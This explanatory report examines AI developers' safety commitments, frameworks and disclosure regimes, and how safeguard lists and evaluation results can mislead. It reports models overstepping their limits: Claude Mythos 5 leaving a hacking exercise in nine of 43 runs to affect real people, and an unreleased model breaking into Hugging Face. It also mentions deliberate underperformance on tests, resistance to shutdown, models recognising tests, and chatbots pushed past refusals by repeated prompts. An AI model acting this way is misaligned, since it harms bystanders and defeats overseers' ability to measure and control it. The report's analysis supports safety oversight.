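| Had published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Had not published a framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

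The twelve in the first row include ten of the original sixteen. xAI replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025.

At least two of the six in the last row had still not published a full framework in June 2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a ranking by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had published no framework. It also urged Mistral to publish a full one. Two other prominent Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not published a framework either, but they had not signed the Seoul commitments, so they had not broken this promise.

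### What companies pledged in New Delhi

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, companies made further voluntary pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants, along with four Indian developers: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

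Companies pledged to publish anonymised, aggregated figures on how people use their AI systems, and to improve the testing of those systems in different languages and cultures. The deadline for the first pledge is the next AI summit, which Switzerland plans to host in Geneva in 2027.

The usage figures could help show an outcome, because they would describe what people do with AI rather than what the company does. But Nolan (2026) explains in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the figures are meant to help policymakers understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They are not meant to show whether AI is causing severe harm.

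The second pledge has more to do with safety, since a filter that stops a dangerous request in English might miss the same request in Hindi. But if a promise to strengthen testing doesn't say how many languages a company will test or how well its model must do, the company could claim to have kept it after running one new test in Tamil.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the risks of AI, told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all". He hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people at the summit had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control of AI with more urgency than ever, but that the official outcome included none of it.

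### Where developers report

Companies can report on the New Delhi pledges through a channel run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The channel began with the G7, whose members agreed in 2023 on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide by the policy research group CAIDP, lists the code's 11 actions, which include identifying risks, securing models and using AI to address global challenges.

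Organisations can use OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, open since February 2025, to describe their practices under the code. The OECD publishes the reports, and the first round produced 25. Organisations report at least once a year and attest that their own answers are accurate, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Because the reports describe practices, a developer can answer fully and truthfully about how it tests its models without giving any test results.

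In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version, with different questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them. More than 50 organisations had already pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). They include Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, attribute this variety to the framework's flexibility. The drawback is that a school's report is hard to compare with OpenAI's.

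### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is much more demanding. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes the underlying duties mandatory. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Regulators presume that a developer that follows the code complies with the act, while other developers have to show compliance another way.

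The code's safety chapter applies to "systemic risk", which in practice means large-scale risks from the most capable models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Each developer that signs has to write a framework and notify the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. In the framework, the developer has to divide each risk into tiers, specify the safeguards it will need at each tier, and justify its criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable. It also has to estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. If the developer changes the framework, it has to log how and why.

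Before releasing a model, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the risks it identified in that model, its analysis of them and its safeguards. The code uses the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Under both the code and the Seoul commitments, each developer decides how much risk is acceptable and is expected to explain why, but under the code the explanation goes to a regulator.

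Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. According to the law firm BCLP, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls were due to start a year later.

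The public may learn less from this than from weaker schemes, because confidentiality rules cover what developers send to the AI Office.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only inside the company. The act also requires a public report with each new frontier model. In this report, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, but they do not have to express the risk as a number.

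Developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give them 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a trade news site. The act will also require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires independent audits.

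Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fine gives companies a reason to word their frameworks cautiously, because a statement that the company "may consider" a pause is hard to violate.

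| Channel | Safeguards | Evaluation results | Estimates of risk | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Description of practices | Description of how the organisation tests | Description of how it assesses risk | Description of how it handles them |
| EU code | In the framework and the report on each model | In the report on each model | A justified decision on whether the risk is acceptable | Reports within days |
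| SB 53 (California) | In the published framework | Summary with each new frontier model | Summary of assessments, with no set measure | Within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | In the published framework | Framework covers how the developer assesses risk | Framework covers how the developer assesses risk | Within 72 hours |

Incident reports are the only entries in the table that describe past harm or near misses. This makes them the nearest equivalent to a country's emissions inventory, but a poor one, because a developer can report only the incidents it hears about and connects to its model. If someone uses a chatbot to plan a crime and never mentions the chatbot, the developer may have nothing to report.

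### Scoring companies on their White House promises

Before Seoul, companies had made eight similar promises to the White House. Seven signed in July 2023, another eight companies that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all sixteen had disclosed by the end of 2024.

The researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. A company scored a point if its own published documents showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as "empowering trust and safety teams".

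The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3% (4 points). Every company had reported what its models could do, which the researchers point out is also good marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned any points for sharing information with the government.

The lowest marks were for protecting model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, Amazon and Google met one each, and the other 11 companies met none. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%. (The paper also prints an average of 22.9%, but this doesn't fit the companies' scores.)

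A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their model weights. If one company kept its weights on isolated machines behind armed guards, another kept them on an ordinary server, and neither disclosed this, both would score zero even though only the first had kept its promise. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have a legitimate reason to be discreet about security.

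Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think it fair to judge companies by what they disclose, because the promises were public and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They also point out that each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company using published information, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves. Their argument supports asking for more disclosure, but it doesn't mean that a score of zero is evidence of poor security.

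Scores can also be too high. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half of the companies did not make models that produce either, and the researchers gave them the points anyway. The other eight companies averaged 84%.

Even when a company has earned a point, that doesn't show that the promise changed what it did. The first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show what they did because of them. The White House set up no monitoring that could have addressed this attribution problem.

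### Scoring the frameworks themselves

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed how complete and firm the companies' written plans are. They scored the twelve published frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A promise that "we will" do something scored higher than a statement that "we may consider" it.

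Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the highest-scoring framework on each criterion, so companies could do much better by borrowing from their rivals.

One group of criteria covers risk tolerance, the most risk that a company is willing to accept. A company could state this as, for example, a number of deaths from biological risks or an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks. All twelve companies scored below 25% on these criteria. They mostly used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. No company published the probability or severity of the risks it had modelled. The Seoul commitments left companies to set their own limits on risk, and most have not clearly stated them.

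Anthropic's score of 34% reflects what its framework contains, not how well the provisions would work, so it doesn't measure how safe the company is compared with a nuclear power station. A company could score well for setting a clear threshold even if that threshold was dangerously high. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, and companies had been writing such frameworks for only about two years.

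The researchers also assumed that companies would keep every promise. xAI, for instance, had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The scores may also understate a company's precautions, since its framework may not mention all of them. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

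### The latest rankings

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than frameworks. Its July 2026 edition used 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, protection for whistleblowers and technical safety research. Seven outside experts graded the evidence, each in the areas they knew best, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The table sets its grades beside the two earlier studies:

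| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House promises | Stelling and colleagues: safety framework | Future of Life Institute: overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
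| Z.ai | Not scored | No framework | D− |
| Alibaba | Not scored | No framework | D− |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% | F |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | No framework | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | No framework | F |

Google scored 77% in the first column and 20% in the second because the studies measured different things. It had published evidence of taking most of the steps it promised the White House, but its framework left a lot to the company's discretion.

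The index also has an area called "current harms", which it describes as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes". Some of its indicators concern real events, such as reported incidents and military use, but many are scores on standard safety tests, which are proxies for outcomes. One of the experts said the area was not fully representative of current harm, and the institute accepts that it probably understates the problem.

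Some indicators are only loosely connected to safety. Companies can gain credit for answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. A company could run careful tests and still disagree with that call. Local law can also affect the grades. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own choices.

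Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three rankings. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because all three rely mainly on what companies publish, which favors companies that disclose a lot. The institute also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess frameworks, although its own experts did the grading. It could not independently verify what companies told it and had to assume that their official reports were true. It also could not assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

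## What does a list of safeguards show, and how can it be gamed?

When an AI developer writes "we have a filter that blocks help with biological weapons", a reader could take the sentence to mean any of five things:

- the developer plans to build the filter
- the filter exists
- it is switched on for every product and every user
- it works
- it is still in place

The sentence is true as soon as the filter exists, but readers tend to assume all of them except the first, which sounds too weak.

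### One filter and five claims

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, which it calls classifiers, screen both what people ask its Claude models and what the models answer. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that in May 2025 it had activated the group of safeguards that includes these classifiers, and that it had been improving them since.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a large gap in its safeguards. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people used these platforms in that time and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic thought that someone planning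 an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. The missed requests appeared only in the raw transcripts, so the filters would have seemed to be working normally to anyone who looked only at the logs.

| Claim | Does the August 2026 report support it? |
|---|---|
| Planned | Yes, though this no longer matters |
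| Exists | Yes |
| On for every product and user | No, at least until April 2026, and Anthropic worries that there may be similar gaps |
| Works | Partly, since testers still find ways past the classifiers |
| Still in place | Only up to 15 July 2026, when the period it covers ends |

After learning of the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent on the platforms during that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. This suggests that few contractors tried to misuse the models, assuming Sonnet 5 recognised the attempts. The review is not evidence that the classifiers work, because they were off at the time.

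A safeguard can also change while keeping its name. After releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retrained the model's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. The company says it checked that the new version still generally reacts to harmful ones. The change was probably an improvement, but test results for the original classifier may not hold for the new one.

Outsiders know about the contractor gap because Anthropic chose to describe it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the company credit for revealing problems it did not have to disclose. He was bothered more by how long the gap lasted and how many conversations it affected than by the mistake itself.

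### The case for reporting safeguards

A developer decides whether to run a filter, so it can fairly promise to run one and be held responsible if it doesn't. It has much less control over how many people try to misuse its model. Such promises can also lead developers to build safeguards. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers to comply with its own safety framework, and that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers.

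Outsiders can check many safeguards without the developer's help. For example, anyone with an account can send a chatbot a borderline question about viruses and see whether it answers. But outsiders can't test safeguards this way on systems the public never uses, such as the contractor platforms.

A list of measures may be the best available evidence of how well a company protects its model weights from theft. If no theft is known, the company's security may be good, or no skilled thief may have tried, or one may have succeeded undetected. An auditor can at least establish who has access to the weights and how the company guards them.

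Readers learn more from a list of safeguards if it refers to a shared scale. RAND, an American research institute, has defined security levels by the attackers each should stop. Anthropic quotes RAND's view that the highest level, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". If a company states its level on this scale, an auditor could check whether the claim is false, which is hard to do with a phrase like "industry-leading security".

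### Vague wording

Anthropic says its public list of practices describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. Readers can't tell from that phrase alone which commitments it has met and which it is still working on.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, is more precise. It lists a classifier that the company plans to deploy "soon", controls that it is still building, and monitoring that it has expanded to "most other forms" of its internal use of AI agents. This wording separates plans from finished work, but a summary such as "Anthropic has added a classifier, new controls and monitoring" can easily lose the distinction. The word "most" is also honest, though readers can't tell from it what the monitoring misses. Outside reviewers can also depend on what the company tells them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes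 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an assessment for METR, is based solely on the company's internal version of its August report.

### Counting measures without their coverage

Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests wherever it is switched on, but a fifth of all dangerous requests arrive through a product where it is off. The filter then stops 76% of the total (0.95 × 0.8). If attackers find out about the unprotected product and all move there, the filter will stop none of their requests. This could happen even if that product accounted for only 1% of the developer's ordinary traffic, so a developer that reports "99% coverage" may have left out the product that receives most of the dangerous requests.

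Anthropic and a group of testers disagreed about coverage shortly before the US midterm elections in November 2026. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on a test of seven chatbots, run for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

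Less than three weeks before the story appeared, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) described how the company was strengthening its election safeguards, which include directing people to accurate voting information. Anthropic responded to the test by saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers did part of their research through its developer interface. The testers said they had separately checked answers from this interface against those from the web version and found them comparable.

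If Anthropic is right, its safeguards exist but don't cover everyone who gets answers from Claude, since other companies build public products with the developer interface. If the testers are right, web users got similar answers despite the safeguards. The testers' comparison was internal, so it may not settle who is right. The safeguards may also have worked as intended against political bias and misuse but done little about outdated deadlines.

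In 2024 Meta told Quartz that a study of election answers had "analyzed the wrong Meta product", because the testers had used a model meant for developers. This objection can be fair, but a company could prevent such disputes by publishing which safeguards run on which products.

NPR also ran a smaller test, in which five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, in which the user often claimed to be in a hurry, all but Google's Gemini produced lists of candidates. Anthropic pointed out that such requests are rare, appearing in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in a one-week sample. But about 0.51% of conversations in that sample concerned elections or voting, so wrong information about voting could reach many more people than lists of candidates do.

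### Listing what is easy

When NPR asked about its findings, Meta replied that it had spent more than $30 billion on safety and security over the past decade. That spending is an input and has little bearing on whether Meta's chatbot recommends candidates. Publishing a policy is easy, too. Anthropic had published one for the midterms and Microsoft had not, but Anthropic's Claude made more errors in the test than Microsoft's Copilot.

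A company that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to meet. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding, by 1 January 2027, at least as many serious weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons classifiers as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early.

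Finishing early may mean that the team did well or that the goal was easy. Anthropic has kept the original wording online, including its statement that it had only "moderate confidence" of success. This is some evidence that the goal was difficult, but the company itself judged whether it had succeeded.

### Missing and late documents

Developers can also publish a safety document late, or never. Of the twenty companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, eight had no full framework around the February 2025 deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists a version of Anthropic's framework from after that deadline, still counted only twelve developers with a framework. If a company has no such document, outsiders have nothing to compare its conduct with.

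Even documents published on schedule can be out of date. Anthropic's August report came out a month after the period it covered, which Mowshowitz considered a long delay given the current pace of AI development. The company had also published a Risk Report in February, when the classifiers had been off for about nine months on the contractor platforms. If nobody at Anthropic had noticed by then, publishing earlier would not have helped.

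### Rewriting a commitment before it binds

A developer about to break a promise can rewrite it first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all revised their frameworks in 2025 and 2026, loosening some rules and tightening others.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and stopped evaluating how persuasive its models are, although recent ones had already reached "medium" risk in this area, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The revision also added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide what they can do. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above medium risk (Fortune, 2025), so one more step up in persuasion could have blocked a release. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by monitoring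 for violations.

Under the new version, OpenAI could release a "high risk" model if it had taken suitable precautions. It would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This changes the baseline to a world that already has the rival's model in it. OpenAI's model may well add little danger to that world, but if every developer adopted this rule, the least careful of them would set the standard for the rest.

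OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the revision focuses more sharply on the risks that matter most and sets stronger requirements for reducing them. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to specific dangers that somebody has named and can measure.

Google, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025, along with the risk that a model might resist being shut down, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), writing for Google DeepMind, said the aim was to stay ahead of emerging risks. The two companies may honestly disagree about how much harm a persuasive model could do.

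Google tightened its framework again in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post on the newsletter frontierrisk, the company now starts to assess and reduce some risks before a model reaches a critical level, and it has adopted a higher security standard for misuse risks, with added protection against insiders.

Anthropic made the most disputed change. Its original policy consisted of if-then commitments: if a model passed a certain level of capability, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced part of this system with what it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals. It gave three main reasons:

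- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety.
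- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It had also considered defining the stricter safeguards so that they were easy to comply with, but decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy. A looser definition would have been harder for outsiders to spot than the restructuring, because the promise would have required much less under the same wording.

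In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. The AI governance research group GovAI concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. But it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

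The revision made it harder to catch Anthropic breaking a promise, because a company can miss a nonbinding goal without violating anything. But it also introduced the regular Risk Reports, one of which revealed the contractor gap. GovAI noted that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several more times. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing the changes in each version. The August report lists new definitions of two thresholds, for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks they should honour it even then, because a commitment is of little use if developers drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient. He also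 expects them to act on a model that is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold.

OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety framework in August 2026. An upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's critical threshold for hacking, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Developers learn the most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, and most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, so the timing may have been reasonable even though it looks suspicious. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run of one kind on hold and tightened its monitoring. It would have had little reason to accept those delays if it only wanted to escape its own rules.

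Anthropic, too, has taken a costly precaution since loosening its policy. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So the revision is poor evidence that the company had stopped caring about safety, but it does leave outsiders with less to hold the company to if it resumes releases too early.

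Some laws now require developers to publish a framework, and companies have written separate documents to comply. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which covers California's law and the EU's code, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond the legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A company with two documents can probably loosen the voluntary one without breaking the law, so it matters which of them a safeguard appears in.

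## What do evaluation results show, and how can they be gamed?

Developers have to run tests to find out whether a model needs a safeguard and whether that safeguard works. A capability evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer network, while a propensity evaluation might test whether it breaks into one it wasn't asked to attack. Safeguard evaluations test protections such as filters.

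None of the three measures harm, so each good result needs further assumptions before it says anything about risk:

| Kind | A reassuring result | What must also be true for the risk to be low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "The model could not plan the attack" | The testers got the model's best work out of it, and nobody else will get better work with more time, money or tools |
| Propensity | "The model never attacked a bystander" | It behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and real tasks resemble the test |
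| Safeguard | "The filter stopped 97% of dangerous requests" | Real attackers are no better than the testers, and the filter is on wherever they try |

Alarming evaluation results rest on fewer assumptions than reassuring ones. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, while one that fails may lack the ability or may only have needed better instructions. But even when a model succeeds, the test network may have been easier to break into than real ones, and turning a score into an estimate of harm takes several more steps.

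A test can also produce a kind of evidence that nobody was looking for. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a capability evaluation on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on and ran the model without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

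AISI therefore learned something about what Mythos 5 tends to do, but not how well Anthropic's safeguards work. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI tests models under permissive conditions to find out whether people could misuse them. This is sensible because a filter would hide abilities that an attacker could use after getting past it. But under these conditions, nine in 43 is not the rate that Anthropic's customers should expect.

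### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task in a single attempt. In ten independent attempts, its chance of solving the task at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰, or about 65%. A developer could truthfully report either figure for the same model.

| Success rate in one attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
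| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Which column matters depends on how people would use the model. A hacker can run a hundred attempts and will notice when one works. Someone who asks for a laboratory procedure ten times may not know which answer is right, so the single-attempt figure is closer to the help they get.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An average score of 10% could instead mean that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine, in which case further attempts would not solve any more tasks. Readers need the results for each task to tell these cases apart.

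The same arithmetic makes safeguards look weaker. If a filter stops 97% of dangerous requests, someone who tries forty wordings of a request has a 70% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the wordings are independent and the developer doesn't close the account first. A developer that wants an impressive number will report the share of requests stopped rather than the share of attackers stopped.

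Rare misbehaviour is easy to miss when a test is run only a few times. Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of AISI's runs. At that rate, a tester would have had about a 79% chance of seeing no overstepping in one run and about a 31% chance of seeing none in five.

### Too little effort

Testers call drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation". They may try different instructions, give the model tools, let it think for longer or train it further on the task. A developer has a reason to put less effort into elicitation when testing for dangerous abilities, because a model that fails those tests may need fewer safeguards before release. It has a reason to put in more effort when it tests the model on mathematics or programming for its advertising. If a developer gives its model a hundred attempts and a full set of tools on a programming test but one attempt and no tools on a test of biological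 weapons knowledge, readers should distrust the second result.

Weak elicitation can also be unintentional. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic cited three sets of tests to argue that its AI had only weak abilities to deceive on complex tasks, but added, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." This candid caveat matters a lot for the conclusion because the argument depends on the model having failed for lack of ability.

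A model might also do badly on purpose. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, has a section on this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The usual remedy is to bring in outside testers, who have no product to launch. Google's report includes independent external testing for those weapons, for hacking and for harmful manipulation. If outside testers get a model to show a dangerous ability that the developer missed, the developer's testing was too weak. If they find nothing, that is only moderately reassuring, because they may have had less time or less access than the developer. Outside testers can also cause trouble themselves, as AISI did when it let Mythos 5 onto the open internet.

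### Results that nobody publishes

A developer can mislead readers by choosing which accurate results to publish. Suppose a filter stops 90% of dangerous requests, and the developer runs tests of 100 requests each. By chance, most of these tests will give a figure between 84% and 96%. If the developer runs ten tests and publishes only the best, it will typically report about 95%, and readers won't be able to tell from the published result that the other nine tests took place.

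The crudest way to game evaluation results is to publish none. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, in apparent violation of promises to the US government and at the Seoul summit. In Seoul, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and the results of risk assessments. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had been tested before release, which reported an action but left out what the tests had found.

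A missing result may only mean that the company is slow to publish. But if withholding results has no consequences, companies with bad results have the most reason to do it. Google has since become much more forthcoming, and its report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long.

Selective publication is harder if a developer says in advance which tests it will run and then reports all of them, including inconclusive ones. Companies can't stay completely silent, because California requires summaries, but they decide what the summaries include.

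### Leaked questions and easy tests

Developers train their models largely on text from the internet, where researchers also publish their tests. If the questions and answers end up in the training data, a model may score well because it remembers them. This makes the model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, and safer than it is on a test of good behaviour, where it may have learned the right response only for the tested scenario.

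Testers can guard against this by keeping their questions secret or writing new ones. If a model does much worse on new questions of the same difficulty, the scores its developer reported probably reflected memorised answers rather than ability. But outsiders can't judge whether a secret test is any good, and secrecy doesn't stop a model from working out that it is being tested. AISI built new scenarios after the July incident, and some models still recognised their purpose.

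A test can also be too easy. If every model scores 98% or more, the results cannot show whether the latest one is safer than the last. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge had a similar weakness once its models passed most of them. A test that is far too hard is no better, since every model scores zero until one suddenly scores higher.

AISI's new scenarios avoided this by recording how far each model went. They divide an attack on an outsider into five stages, from looking into a possible victim to trying to deliver malicious code. All eight models often reached the first stage, so they would have looked much alike if AISI had measured only that. The rates at which they reached the last stage ranged from 0% to 60%.

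### When a safety score measures general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety tests measure anything beyond how capable a model is. If they don't, a developer can train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which the researchers called safetywashing.

They first took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's 12 scores into one capability score using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This score captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then compared the models' order on the capability score with their order on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means that the two orders are identical,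 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% |
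| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, the American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores therefore correlated with general ability about as strongly as scores on the two mathematics sections correlate with each other.

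A developer in 2024 could expect its ETHICS score to rise without any safety work, like a country whose chosen indicator was already improving. The improvement may still be real, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people. But to credit it to safety work, the developer would have to show that its model does better than others of similar ability. Ren and colleagues recommend that the makers of safety tests publish how closely scores correlate with capability, though they add that a low correlation doesn't make a test good.

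They also found an example in practice. BBQ, a test of social bias, pairs ambiguous questions with clear-cut ones that its creators included only as a contrast. Scores on the clear-cut questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind had reported them as a measure of safety.

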